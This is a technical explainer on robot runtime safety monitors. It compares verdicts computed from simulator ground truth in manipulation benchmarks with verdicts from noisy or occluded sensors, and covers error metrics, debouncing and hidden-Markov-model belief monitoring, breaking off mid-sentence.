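# Safety monitors that rely on simulator ground truth, and what happens when they must use sensors

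## The same safety rule checked from true state and from sensors

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a robot or software agent against a safety rule at each step as it runs and reports any violation. Engineers use monitors because proving in advance that a complex system is safe in every situation is often impractical. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes monitoring as more scalable than such proofs but with weaker guarantees. Many monitors run first in a simulator, where they can look up the exact position of every object. In a real kitchen or warehouse, they must rely on cameras, force sensors and logs. The same behaviour can therefore get different verdicts in the two settings, so a safety score from simulation may not apply to a deployed machine.

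A robot arm in a simulated kitchen might reach across the counter for a bowl and rest its elbow against the side of a toaster that faces away from every camera. *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) introduced SafeManip, a robot manipulation benchmark whose rules make this run unsafe once the contact has lasted more than 20 frames, or about one second, even if the arm picks up the bowl and completes the task. The physics engine, MuJoCo, detects contacts between shapes in the scene and records them in an array, without using a camera. The benchmark sets no minimum force or penetration depth, so a recorded contact counts even if MuJoCo leaves it out of the force computation. The policy, the neural network that chooses the arm's movements, never receives this array. A monitor limited to the policy's camera images would classify the run as safe.

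### States, observations, predicates and traces

The state of the world at a given moment is the full set of facts about it, including where the elbow and the toaster are and how fast each is moving. Privileged state is the part that an evaluator can read and the deployed system cannot. An observation is what the deployed system receives, such as an image, a force reading or a line in a log. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the link between them as a function from states to observations. That function usually loses information. An elbow touching the toaster and an elbow one millimetre away may produce the same image, a condition known as partial observability. If the rule allows one of those states and forbids the other, no procedure that uses only that image can classify both correctly.

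A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about one moment, such as "the gripper is touching the glass". With privileged state, a few lines of geometry are enough to compute it. With only observations, someone has to build an estimator, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that each added classifier or detector brings its own calibration errors and depends on the setting it came from. They instead use a pretrained vision network to turn each camera image into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar scenes lie close together. The predicate holds when the distance between the current embedding and that of a reference image is below a threshold, which someone still has to choose.

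A trace records which predicates hold at each step. One physical run yields two traces, one computed from the true state and one from the observations. Applying the same rule to both gives a reference verdict and a sensor-based verdict.

### From a rule to an automaton

"Do not touch the toaster" concerns single moments. Other rules depend on order, and a useful example from SafeManip is "once grasped, hold steadily until released". In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences, it reads

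□(grasped → (steady U released))

where □ means "always" and U means "until". Standard software translates such a formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a few modes and a table of moves between them. For this rule it has three modes: idle, holding and violated. At every frame the automaton takes in the current predicates and makes one move. A grasp that starts steadily takes it from idle to holding. A release takes it back to idle. If the object becomes unsteady before the release, the automaton goes to violated and stays there. The current mode is all it has to remember, however long the run, and this makes such monitors cheap enough to run live.

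The "violated" mode is permanent because once the frames so far have settled the verdict, no continuation can change it. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) calls this mode a trap state. A monitor sees only a finite beginning of the system's behaviour, and as Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) explain in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, only some beginnings are definitive. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore gave monitors three possible answers: true, false and inconclusive. For an "always" rule, a monitor can answer "false" after one bad frame but can't answer "true" until the run is over.

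Because recordings end, SafeManip uses the version of the logic for finite traces, which De Giacomo and Vardi examined in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. In this version, a strict reading of "until released" requires a release, so a robot that is still holding its bowl correctly when the recording stops has broken the rule. Huang and colleagues use a weaker form of "until" that allows this case.

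The monitor cannot leave the violated mode, so a single wrong predicate value can determine the verdict for the whole run. In the run below, the robot never breaks the rule, but in frame 3 its gripper blocks the camera's view and the estimator wrongly reports an unsteady grasp.

| Frame | True predicates | Automaton on true predicates | Predicates estimated from the camera | Automaton on the estimates |
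|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hand empty | idle | hand empty | idle |
| 2 | grasped, steady | holding | grasped, steady | holding |
| 3 | grasped, steady | holding | grasped, not steady | violated |
| 4 | grasped, steady | holding | grasped, steady | violated |
| 5 | released | idle | released | violated |

Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, call this kind of error corruption: one entry of the trace changes into another. They also model lost, reordered and repeated entries. If the channel loses the only frame in which the object slipped, the violation disappears from the trace. If two frames arrive in the wrong order, a bowl that rolls a little after a proper release can look as if it moved before the release, and the automaton reports a violation that never happened. Repeating a frame does not affect the grasp rule, though it would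 affect a rule that counts frames. As ordinary examples of such faults, Ferguson and colleagues mention messages from the Mars Science Laboratory that arrive out of order, and dropped drone telemetry that produces spurious readings and forces engineers to tune their monitors by hand.

### Three uses of privileged state

A safety method whose developers read the simulator's memory can still be useful outside the simulator, depending on what they used the data for.

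One use of the simulator's true state is grading an evaluation. SafeManip does this with a monitor that runs over the recorded states of each run, outside the policy's control loop, and produces a score. The score describes what happened in the simulator. The contact list is not needed once the score is computed, and the deployed robot does not depend on the score.

Another use of the true state is to label data. Kapoor and colleagues take held-out runs in which every frame has a true label, and search for the embedding distance that best separates the frames where the predicate holds from the rest. Once the labels have been used to set this threshold, the monitor needs only images. Physical laboratories can get similar labels at greater expense by putting markers on people and objects and tracking them with a motion-capture system. If the deployed robot meets scenes unlike the labelled ones,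 the threshold may be wrong, and the robot will have nothing on board to correct it.

Running a live monitor is the only use of privileged state that deployment rules out, because there is no contact list to read outside the simulator. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this among the limitations of their benchmark. They write that moving its rules to hardware depends on computing the predicates from onboard sensors, and that a real deployment would also require measuring how much perception errors reduce the monitor's reliability.

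### Counting the errors

Measuring that loss means comparing the two verdicts case by case. A missed violation is a case that the reference verdict calls a violation and the sensor-based verdict calls safe. A false alarm is the opposite. Four summary figures are in common use:

- Precision is the share of alarms that correspond to real violations.
- Recall is the share of real violations that raise an alarm.
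- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low whenever either one is low.
- Agreement is the share of all cases in which the two verdicts coincide.

Agreement is the easiest of these measures to understand and the most likely to mislead, because violations are rare. In SafeManip's larger simulated kitchen suite, robot policies broke the rule in 6.6% of instances, where an instance is one rule applied to one run. Human operators steering the robot by hand broke it in 0.73%. A monitor that never raises an alarm would therefore agree with the reference verdict in 93.4% of instances for the policies and 99.3% for the humans. The table shows this effect for three invented monitors on 1,000 instances, 66 of them violations.

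| Monitor | Violations caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alarm | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 0 | 93.4% |
| Catches half | 33 | 33 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 93.4% |
| Catches most | 60 | 47 | 56% | 91% | 0.69 | 94.7% |

The silent monitor and the one that catches half of the violations score equally on agreement, and the best of the three scores only slightly higher. Precision is also an imperfect measure because it depends on how common violations are. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of violations and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe cases. At a violation rate of 6.6%, about 56% of its alarms are real. At 0.73%, only about 12% are, although the monitor has not changed and its agreement is about 95% both times. Moving a monitor from robots that often violate the rule to robots that rarely do will therefore lower its precision.

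Published results show the same pattern. Kapoor and colleagues simulated 100 runs of a small vehicle and compared their image-based predicates with the true ones. F1 was between 0.80 and 0.85, while agreement was above 96%. They then moved the threshold for "the vehicle has reached its goal" to miss fewer true events. Recall rose from 0.83 to 0.93, precision fell from 0.87 to 0.79, and agreement hardly changed. F1, calculated from those precision and recall figures, is about 0.85 at both settings, but the share of true events missed fell from 17% to 7%. That share would matter most if the event were a person stepping into the robot's path, and neither F1 nor agreement shows it.

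The reference verdict also depends on its own settings. SafeManip tolerates a forbidden contact for 20 frames so that brief grazes do not count. A force sensor that correctly registered a half-second bump against the toaster would therefore be counted as giving a false alarm.

### A 10 cm rule and a 3 cm sensor

A numerical example shows how sensor error affects a verdict. The rule is that the robot must always stay at least 10 cm from a person. The sensor's error follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 3 cm. The person stands still 12 cm away, so the robot is following the rule.

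The monitor raises a false alarm whenever the reading falls below 10 cm. This happens when the sensor reads more than 2 cm too low, or two-thirds of a standard deviation, which has a chance of about 25% per frame. The "always" rule must hold in every frame, and SafeManip's rate is 20 frames per second. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 readings in one second stay above 10 cm is 0.7475 to the power of 20, or about 0.3%. In the other 99.7% of cases, the monitor wrongly reports a violation.

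The usual remedy is debouncing, where the monitor reports a problem only after several alarms in a row. SafeManip does this even with perfect information, waiting five frames before it registers a grasp or release, because simulated contacts flicker too. In the distance example, requiring three consecutive alarms cuts the chance of a report from any given three frames to 0.25 cubed, or about 1.6%. Such a run could start at any of 18 places in the full 20 frames, and the chance of at least one is still about one in five. That is much lower than the 99.7% without debouncing, but still too high for a robot that works all day.

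Requiring three alarms makes the monitor miss brief violations. With a perfect sensor, it would miss every violation that lasts a single frame, because that frame can produce only one alarm. With the noisy sensor, it catches such a violation only when neighbouring frames happen to add false alarms. If a person comes to 8 cm for one frame and is at 12 cm otherwise, the monitor catches the violation about 12% of the time. A person can move a significant distance in one frame. Under ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, designers assume that a person closer than half a metre moves at 2 metres per second if nothing measures the actual speed. At 20 frames per second that is 10 cm per frame, so a hand can use up the entire permitted distance between one image and the next. While the monitor waits for two more frames, the hand can move another 20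 cm.

All of these figures assume that each frame's error is independent of the others, which is rarely true of real sensors. Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026), in *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise*, split the error into a part that is new for every reading and an offset that is unknown but fixed for the whole run, such as a calibration fault. Suppose the 3 cm spread came entirely from the offset, so that some sensors always read short and others always read long. At 12 cm, a quarter of the sensors would then raise an alarm in every frame and the rest in none. The false-alarm rate over 20 frames would be 25% instead of 99.7%, and requiring three alarms in a row would not lower it, because the second and third readings add no information. A sensor that reads 3 cm too long is dangerous because it measures a person 8 cm away as 11 cm away for as long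 as the person stands there. Glare or a sleeve in front of the lens can have a similar effect while it lasts.

A fixed offset is useful in one way, because readings taken at different times constrain it. Finkbeiner and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot whose position estimates all passed when the monitor checked them one at a time. Together, the estimates showed that the robot must have broken the rule at least once, because one measurement was compatible with the rule only if the offset was positive, and a later measurement ruled that out. Detecting this required the complete recording. Their live monitor has to work within a fixed amount of memory, so it gives up this ability to reassess earlier readings.

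Industrial practice deals with sensor error mainly by increasing the distance between the person and the robot. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods...*, give the specification's formula, which adds how far the person and the robot can move before the system reacts, the robot's stopping distance, how far a limb can intrude before the sensor detects it, and separate terms for the uncertainty in the person's and the robot's positions. To measure the uncertainty in the person's position, they compared a depth camera and several neural networks with motion capture. The best method placed body parts to within 15 cm in depth at ranges below 4 metres. At 6 metres the error could exceed half a metre, and in certain poses one of the networks failed to detect the person at all, which a normal distribution of errors does not account for. They tested only one person, so the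 true spread is probably wider. Even so, the camera's measured error at close range is larger than the entire 10 cm in the example.

Adding a margin to the alarm threshold reduces missed violations but causes more false alarms. To miss no more than 5% of frames in which the person is exactly 10 cm away, the monitor with the 3 cm sensor would have to sound its alarm at any reading below 14.9 cm. It would then raise a false alarm in 84% of frames at a distance of 12 cm, and the robot would have to stay almost 20 cm away to reduce the false alarm rate to 5%.

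## What robot safety benchmarks read from the simulator

The safety benchmarks for robot arms that appeared in 2025 and 2026 need no such margins because they read distances, contacts and forces directly from the simulator's memory. Their rules can be as fine as a 5-millimetre limit on how far the robot may nudge a neighbouring object.

### How SafeManip turns simulator state into predicates

SafeManip, released in May 2026, covers two existing suites of simulated tasks, RoboCasa365 (kitchen tasks) and LIBERO (tabletop tasks). Both save the simulator's state 20 times a second. From each saved state, the monitor reads the full contact list, the pose and velocity of every body, the joint positions of doors and drawers, and the collision meshes, the surfaces the physics engine uses to detect contact. Huang and colleagues turn these readings into 52 predicates, which they combine into 20 rules.

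An object counts as grasped when at least two finger parts touch it in the same frame and the finger joints have closed past a set position. To decide whether the grasp is steady, the program calculates where the object would be if it had moved rigidly with the hand since the previous frame, and accepts a difference of up to 3 cm or 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees). Because the program compares only consecutive frames, it catches jolts but misses gradual slipping. An object could slide through the fingers at almost 60 cm per second without breaking this rule, although a separate rule checks whether the grasp ended in a deliberate release.

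After a release, the object must settle on a suitable support (food may not end up on the floor). It must be almost still relative to that support, and the gripper's mesh must be more than 1 cm from the object's mesh.

The monitor lists every contact between the robot, or the object in its grip, and anything else in the scene. It then removes the contacts that the task requires, such as fingers on the target bowl or a hand on a drawer handle, and treats the rest as forbidden. This works only because the simulator labels every shape with the object it belongs to.

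The contamination rule depends on facts that no camera could show. The monitor reads whether an item is raw from the simulator's metadata and from a catalogue of object properties that Huang and colleagues compiled. When the robot touches raw meat for more than 20 frames, the monitor marks it as contaminated. Contamination also spreads between objects, for example from the meat to a chopping board and on to a plate, without changing the rendered image of the plate. The monitor tracks the contaminated spots on each surface.

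In addition to the five-frame wait for grasps and the 20-frame tolerance for contacts, the monitor counts a pick as begun only after the gripper has kept moving closer to an object for 10 frames. The approach can pause for up to 10 frames. A released object must settle within 100 frames (5 seconds), and a robot that has jammed a drawer against an obstacle must start backing off within the same time.

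The 5-frame window is based on recorded stability readings, in which noise lasted one or two frames and genuine stable periods lasted at least seven, so five falls in the gap. Huang and colleagues found no such gap for contacts. They set the tolerance at the 90th percentile of measured contact durations and describe it as a policy choice.

SafeManip uses a recovery rule to restart a violated automaton once the hazard is over, so one run can contain several violations of the same safety rule. The benchmark divides the number of violations by the number of triggered events, which are the occasions when the safety rule applies, such as each new grasp. This prevents a robot from appearing safe just because it barely moved.

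### Forces, particles and event order in other benchmarks

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, evaluated policies on the same two suites but measured how badly each run broke a rule. Their rules use signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities. It returns a robustness margin, a number saying how far the run was from the boundary between keeping and breaking the rule. For the rule that contact force must always stay below 200 newtons, the margin is

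ρ = min over all t of (200 − F(t))

where F(t) is the largest contact force at step t. A run that peaks at 150 newtons has a margin of +50, one that peaks at 201 has −1, and one that peaks at 500 has −300. To compare violations measured in different units, Fan and colleagues divide the depth of each by a fixed scale and cap the result at 1. The scale for force is 200 newtons, so the 201-newton run scores 0.005 and the 500-newton run scores 1.

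The benchmark has eight families of rules. Three limit contact force, and the others limit how far neighbouring objects move (5 mm), how far a carried object tilts (15 degrees), how far it slips in the grip (2 cm), the torque in the arm's joints, and contact between parts of the arm. A registry switches off rules that the task would force the robot to break. For example, sliding a wine bottle into a rack requires a tilt of about 60 degrees.

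*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 new tasks in which a robot can finish the job unsafely or fail at it safely. Its simulator uses the PhysX engine, which can represent liquid as particles. A liquid counts as spilled when more than 15% of its particles have left the container, and an object counts as dropped when it falls to within 5 cm of the floor. An object counts as upright while its tilt stays below a limit that ranges from 45 degrees for cluttered tableware to 15 degrees for containers of liquid. Automaton monitors like SafeManip's then check rules such as "the jar stays on the table until it is closed".

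ManiGuard sorts runs into four classes by task success and safety, and also records whether the arm ever touched a relevant object. Policies not trained on the benchmark's tasks looked safe in 78–83% of runs, but much of this apparent safety came from runs where the arm touched no relevant object. When it did touch one, the policies broke a rule in 30–54% of runs.

*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the order of events, with 97 tasks built around hazards that arise before, during or after the main movement. In one task, the robot must move a coffee can that is holding up a bottle. The evaluator reports a violation if the robot commits to moving the can before the bottle is no longer at risk. For hazards during the movement, it checks contacts, clearances and whether a heavy object passes through a protected space above a fragile one. Once the task is complete, the robot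 holds still for five seconds while the evaluator checks whether anything rolls, slides or falls. The evaluator uses object poses, contact pairs, support relations and velocities for scoring, all of which are hidden from the policy.

Three other benchmarks also score safety from inside the simulator:

- **OopsieVerse** converts contact forces, temperature changes and contact with liquid into damage. As Fan and colleagues describe it, every object has a health value from 0 to 100, and a run counts as safe only if all of them stay above 95. This requires adding a damage model to the simulator, with parameters that people set by hand for each object.
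- **SafeLIBERO** is a version of LIBERO on which the developers of a safety layer called AEGIS test their method. Peng and colleagues group it with benchmarks that mainly check predicates on single states, so it has limited means of expressing rules about order.
- **VLA-Arena** writes safety constraints into the definition of each task and adds up a cost along the run. A long, mild violation can therefore cost as much as a short, severe one.

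### Successful runs that broke a rule

All four benchmarks described in detail above found that robots often complete a task unsafely. Three of them give the share of successful runs that broke at least one rule.

| Benchmark | Policies tested | Successful runs that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA-Bench, tabletop tasks | 18 | about 20% on average |
| SafeVLA-Bench, kitchen tasks | 9 | 38–56%, depending on the policy |
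| ManiGuard | 4, trained on its demonstrations | 6–21%, depending on the policy |
| SafeStage | 4, with ordinary instructions | 71% overall |

Huang and colleagues report a share of all runs instead, successful or not: 29–42% in the kitchen suite and 3–27% on the tabletop.

These figures differ mostly because the tasks and rules differ. Luo and colleagues designed every SafeStage task to have a direct but unsafe way to finish it, so their 71% does not estimate how often a robot would cause trouble in an ordinary kitchen.

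Comparisons within one benchmark are more informative, because every policy faces the same tasks and the same exact rules. In the kitchen tests by Fan and colleagues, the policy with the highest success rate (82%) ranked sixth of nine on safety. Huang and colleagues compared three ways of training the same model. Its success rate rose from 17.8% to 54.7%, but violations per triggered event (each time a rule came into play) stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. A noisy monitor could easily have obscured this result, especially if its errors varied with how the robot moved.

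Safety labels from a simulator can also improve a policy that has no access to them. Fan and colleagues collected pairs of successful runs that started from the same state, one safe and one unsafe, and trained a policy to prefer the safe one. On new starting positions, its share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average, while its success rate fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.7%. In almost all of the unsafe examples, the robot pushed a neighbouring object more than 5 mm.

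This is good evidence of which policies break a given rule more often in simulation. It does not show how many of those violations a camera, a force sensor or a person in the kitchen would have detected.

### Checking the verdicts against people

Huang and colleagues tested their monitor on recordings of people steering the robot by hand. A reviewer confirmed all 81 violations it reported and all 19 sampled safe verdicts. The reviewer could see the monitor's verdict, a timeline of each predicate and a replay of the simulator's state next to the video. The agreement is good evidence that the monitor applies its rules as intended, but it does not test whether someone would notice the violations unaided. The 19 safe verdicts are also too few to rule out missed violations. Even if they were a random sample, a perfect result would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 15% among safe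 verdicts.

Huang and colleagues then varied seven of the monitor's thresholds one at a time. Only one, the tolerance for forbidden contact, changed any of the 6,680 verdicts. Agreement with the reviewer was 100% for settings up to 20 frames and fell to 75% at 40. They take this as support for their choice of 20, but the drop partly follows from the method. The monitor had found the contact violations using the 20-frame setting, so every violation had lasted longer than that, and only a longer tolerance could stop the monitor from reporting them.

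Luo and colleagues ran a stricter comparison by hiding the automatic verdict from their reviewers. The reviewers watched rendered videos of 240 runs, 80 for each stage, and judged each one against the safety requirement for its task. The automatic evaluator reported 167 violations. The reviewers agreed with 160 of these and reported two others that the evaluator did not. Measured against their judgments, the evaluator had a precision of 95.8% and a recall of 98.8%.

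If the simulator's verdict is instead taken as the reference, people watching video missed 7 of 167 violations, or about 4%, and raised two false alarms. Luo and colleagues caution that brief contacts, small clearance violations and subtle changes in geometry can be hard to see in rendered video, so some of the seven may be real violations that the reviewers overlooked. Both the reviewers and the evaluator may also have missed other violations.

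A 4% miss rate is encouraging for detecting violations from images, but the conditions were favourable. The reviewers knew which hazard to look for, and they judged recordings, so they didn't have to react in time. Many of the tasks also involve events that are easy to see, such as a bottle falling over. A robot's onboard monitor would have to work live, often with the robot's arm blocking the view.

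### Exact readings from approximate physics

A simulator's state exactly records the simulation, but the simulation may differ from what would happen in a real kitchen. For example, MuJoCo resolves contact once per step, which smooths out short, hard impacts, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the recorded force magnitudes are partly artefacts of the engine. In a typical violating run in their tests, the longest stretch above 200 newtons was a single step (50 milliseconds) on the tabletop and four steps in the kitchen. When they counted only violations lasting at least two consecutive steps, 64% of the tabletop force violations and 30% of the kitchen ones disappeared.

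The 200-newton limit is itself a proxy, which Fan and colleagues took from the ISO/TS 15066 limits for contact with people and applied to furniture and other objects. At this limit, the average share of successful kitchen runs that broke a rule was 46%. It would be 71% with a limit of 100 newtons and 26% with 500. The ranking of policies is more stable. Across six moderate changes to the thresholds, its average rank correlation with the original was 0.84, where 1 means an identical order. Halving the force limit was the most disruptive change and reduced the correlation for the safety ranking to 0.55.

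Two benchmarks can also give different results for the same event, even with perfect information, because they define unsafe contact differently. If a robot's forearm hits a cupboard with 300 newtons and bounces off within a tenth of a second, SafeVLA-Bench counts a violation because of the force, but SafeManip does not because the contact is too short. If the forearm rests lightly against the cupboard for two seconds, only SafeManip counts a violation.

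Other problems come from what the simulator or the rules leave out. RoboCasa365 has no washing skill, so SafeManip treats contamination as permanent for the rest of the run. The tasks often start with raw food already touching other things, so Huang and colleagues attribute contamination to the benchmark rather than the policy. In one kitchen task that Fan and colleagues tested, moving an item from a drawer to the counter, every successful run by every policy broke a rule. They leave open whether the task requires the contact that broke the rule or the rule is too strict. Peng and colleagues state that a safe verdict in ManiGuard means only that the run broke none of the rules they had written.

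### What sensors would have to replace

Fan and colleagues also worked out how a physical robot could obtain each of the nine signals their rules use. They judged that standard equipment already provides three, five need calibration against the particular robot and its sensors, and one needs extra equipment outside the robot. The first five rows of the table follow their analysis. The last three extend it to predicates from SafeManip and ManiGuard, naming the most likely sensor for each. The failures in the last column are mostly general weaknesses of such sensors, and the benchmarks did not measure them.

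| Predicate | What the simulator supplies | What would replace it | How the replacement can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm is pressing on furniture | Force at each contact between arm and furniture | Joint-torque sensors or motor current, with a model of the arm | Friction and model error hide light contacts |
| The held object is pressing on furniture | Force at each contact between object and furniture | Force sensor in the wrist | Unknown contents make the object's weight uncertain, and the error looks like contact force |
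| A neighbouring object has moved 5 mm | Exact position of every object | External cameras or tracking markers | The arm blocks the view, or a depth camera misreads clear glass |
| The carried object has tilted 15 degrees | Orientation of the object | Wrist angle from the joint sensors, or a wrist camera | The object turns in the fingers while the wrist stays level |
| The gripper is holding something | Contacts on the fingers | Finger width and grip force | A thin or soft object barely changes either reading |
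| A released object has settled | Support contacts, speed and distance between meshes | Camera tracking | A cupboard wall or the robot's hand hides the object |
| Liquid has spilled | Share of particles outside the container | Camera, or a scale under the container | Clear liquid is hard to see, and the original amount may be unknown |
| The gripper is contaminated | "Raw" labels and a full history of contacts | Object recognition and a record of every touch | Clean and contaminated surfaces look alike, and one unseen touch makes the record wrong |

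Some of the simulator's information has no equivalent on the robot. If the arm pushes a pan into a glass, the simulator lists the contact between pan and glass separately, but no sensor mounted on the robot can measure that force directly. A force sensor also measures the combined effect of everything touching the arm, so a monitor has to estimate how much comes from a permitted contact with a drawer handle and how much from a forbidden one with the cupboard.

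Even in simulation, camera images are less reproducible than the simulator's state. Peng and colleagues started two runs from the same state and random seed, and 39% of the pixels in the first overview image differed because of the way the renderer traces light. These differences changed the robot's actions enough that the runs ended at different times. A predicate computed from the state would have had the same value at the start of both runs, but an image-based one close to its threshold might not have.

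Neither Huang and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues measured how many violations a sensor-based monitor would miss. Huang and colleagues propose a follow-up study that would use onboard sensors and retune SafeManip's time windows for real physics. In ManiGuard's tests on a physical arm, a human operator had to score safety because the automaton requires simulator state.

Fan and colleagues ran a small trial on a low-cost arm called the SO-101, where they could apply only two of their eight families of rules. Four families needed calibrated force or torque sensing, which the arm lacks. The tilt rule did not apply because the packages were sealed, and they left out the rule about the arm touching itself because they had not validated a model for detecting it. One of the authors judged the remaining two, on moving neighbouring objects and keeping a stable grip, from video. This meant replacing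 the 5 mm limit on moving other objects with a check for whether anything visibly moved or tipped. The robot completed the task in 26 of 40 runs, and in four of those 26 the object slipped or fell before the intended release but still landed in the box.

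## Inferring a violation from incomplete observations

A monitor that cannot read contacts and positions directly can still calculate how likely a violation is if it has a model of how the situation changes and how the sensors respond. Much of the theory for this comes from research on ordinary software with gaps in its logs, and it applies equally to a robot with a blocked camera. But the monitor cannot distinguish some violations from safe behaviour, because they produce exactly the same sensor readings.

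### Hidden Markov models and the forward algorithm

A hidden Markov model describes a system whose state nobody observes directly. It consists of a finite set of states and three kinds of probability:

- ι(s), the probability that the system starts in state s
- P(s, s′), the probability that it moves from s to s′ in one step
- O(s, z), the probability that the sensors produce observation z when the state is s

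The model assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, and that each observation depends only on the state at that moment. A sensor that reads 3 cm too long all day breaks the second assumption, unless the state includes the offset.

The monitor keeps a belief b(s), the probability that the system is now in state s given everything observed so far. The forward algorithm revises this belief at each step, first by predicting and then by updating:

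Predict: b⁻(s′) = Σₛ b(s) · P(s, s′)

Update: b(s′) = b⁻(s′) · O(s′, z) / Σᵤ b⁻(u) · O(u, z)

The prediction moves the belief forward one time step before the new reading arrives. The update multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of getting that reading in that state, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The monitor can discard old readings because, under the model, the belief already contains all the information they provide about the state.

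Take a robot that works beside a doorway. At each step, a person enters the empty doorway with probability 0.05, and a person who is there leaves with probability 0.2. A detector fires 90% of the time when someone is there and 10% of the time when nobody is. The doorway starts empty, so the predicted probability of a person at step 1 is 0.05. If the detector fires, the update gives

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 0.32

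The detector is right 90% of the time, and yet this first alarm is more likely to be false than true, because an empty doorway is so much more common. For step 2, the prediction is 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.68 × 0.05 ≈ 0.29. If the detector fires again, the probability rises to

0.29 × 0.9 / (0.29 × 0.9 + 0.71 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79

### The probability that a rule has been broken

The belief gives the chance that someone is in the doorway now. A safety rule such as "nobody may enter while the robot is working" concerns the whole run, so the monitor also has to track the rule's automaton. It does this by treating the hidden state s and the automaton's mode q as a single combined state. Udupa and Fu (2026), in *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring*, write the probability of moving from one pair to another as

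P((s, q), (s′, q′)) = P(s, s′) if q′ is the mode that the automaton enters from q on seeing s′, and 0 otherwise

The forward algorithm then runs on the pairs as before. The probability that the rule has been broken is the sum of the probabilities of all pairs in the violated mode. The table continues the doorway example with two silent steps after the two alarms.

| Step | Detector | Someone is there now | Someone has been there at some point |
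|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | alarm | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 3 | silent | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| 4 | silent | 0.02 | 0.52 |

The probability of being in the violated mode falls from 0.81 to 0.52 here, even though the automaton can never leave that mode. The absence of further alarms is evidence that the earlier ones were false, so the estimated probability that a violation occurred goes down. A monitor that converts each reading into a yes or no before passing it to the automaton cannot make this correction, so one bad frame can decide its verdict for the whole run.

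If the detector never fires, the probability that someone is there now stays below 1%. But each step adds a small chance that someone came and went unnoticed, so after about 500 silent steps the probability that the rule has been broken at some point reaches 50%.

Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues (2011) developed this approach for computer programs in *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*. Checking every event slows a program down, so a monitor may switch itself off for short periods, which leaves gaps in the trace. The paper fills these gaps using a hidden Markov model of the program. During a gap, the monitor predicts without updating. If the doorway detector's second reading were missing, the probability that someone is there now would fall from 0.32 to 0.29, and the probability that someone has been there would rise to 0.36.

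Bartocci and Grosu (2013), in *Monitoring with uncertainty*, describe how to use the method in practice. Engineers can learn the model from complete traces recorded beforehand. If the length of a gap is uncertain, the calculation averages over the possible lengths. The original algorithm often took more than ten times as much computing time as monitoring the events themselves. One remedy was to calculate the beliefs in advance and store them in a table, which is fast but can take a lot of memory. Another was a particle filter, which replaces the exact belief with a set of guesses. Each guess moves at random according to the model and gets a weight for how well it explains the latest event. The filter then draws a new set in proportion to the weights. More guesses give a better estimate but take longer to process.

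Filling in a gap this way assumes that readings go missing for reasons unrelated to what they would have shown. That assumption is reasonable when the monitor switches itself off to save time. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that is due to receive a control message every 30 minutes. While the rover is driving itself, 90% of messages are routine pings, 5% order maximum speed, 3% order a stop and 2% order low speed. If a message fails to arrive, the rover can assign those same probabilities to the missing message or query nearby rovers about what they received.

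On a robot arm the assumption often fails, because the arm tends to block the camera just when the hand reaches the object. The modeller can handle this by treating "no view" as an observation. Suppose the view into the doorway is blocked 30% of the time when someone is standing there and 5% of the time otherwise. A blocked view at step 2 would then raise the probability of a person to 0.71, compared with 0.29 if the gap were ignored.

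### From a probability to an alarm

The monitor decides whether to raise an alarm by comparing the probability with a threshold. Starting from an empty doorway, two steps can produce only four possible records, few enough to calculate exact error rates for the question "is someone there now?" Someone is there in 8.75% of cases.

| Threshold | Records that trigger an alarm | People missed | False alarms when the doorway is empty |
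|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | alarm, alarm | 58% | 1% |
| 0.2 | any record that ends in an alarm | 10% | 10% |
| 0.02 | any record with an alarm in it | 5% | 20% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor misses most people because more than half of them have only just stepped in and could not have set off two true alarms.

One way to choose a threshold is to compare the costs of the two errors. Raising the alarm is worthwhile if the probability p of a person, times the cost of a miss, exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. The break-even point is

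threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The thresholds in the table are therefore right for someone who considers a miss as bad as a false alarm, four times as bad, or 49 times as bad, provided the model's probabilities are correct. Engineers who doubt those probabilities can instead calibrate the threshold on labelled cases.

### Choices without known probabilities

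Some events have no known probability. In *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021) consider an aircraft about to land while a maintenance vehicle drives near the runway. A camera system reports the vehicle's position with known error rates, which fall as the aircraft gets closer, but how the driver will behave is unknown. A Markov decision process can represent both the camera's errors and the driver's behavior, because it allows several possible actions in each state and gives probabilities only for what follows each action.

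Each state in this model has a risk r(s), such as the probability of a collision within the next few steps. For any fixed way of choosing the actions, the forward algorithm gives a belief, and the risk of the situation is the average of r(s) under that belief. The monitor reports the worst case over all possible ways of choosing:

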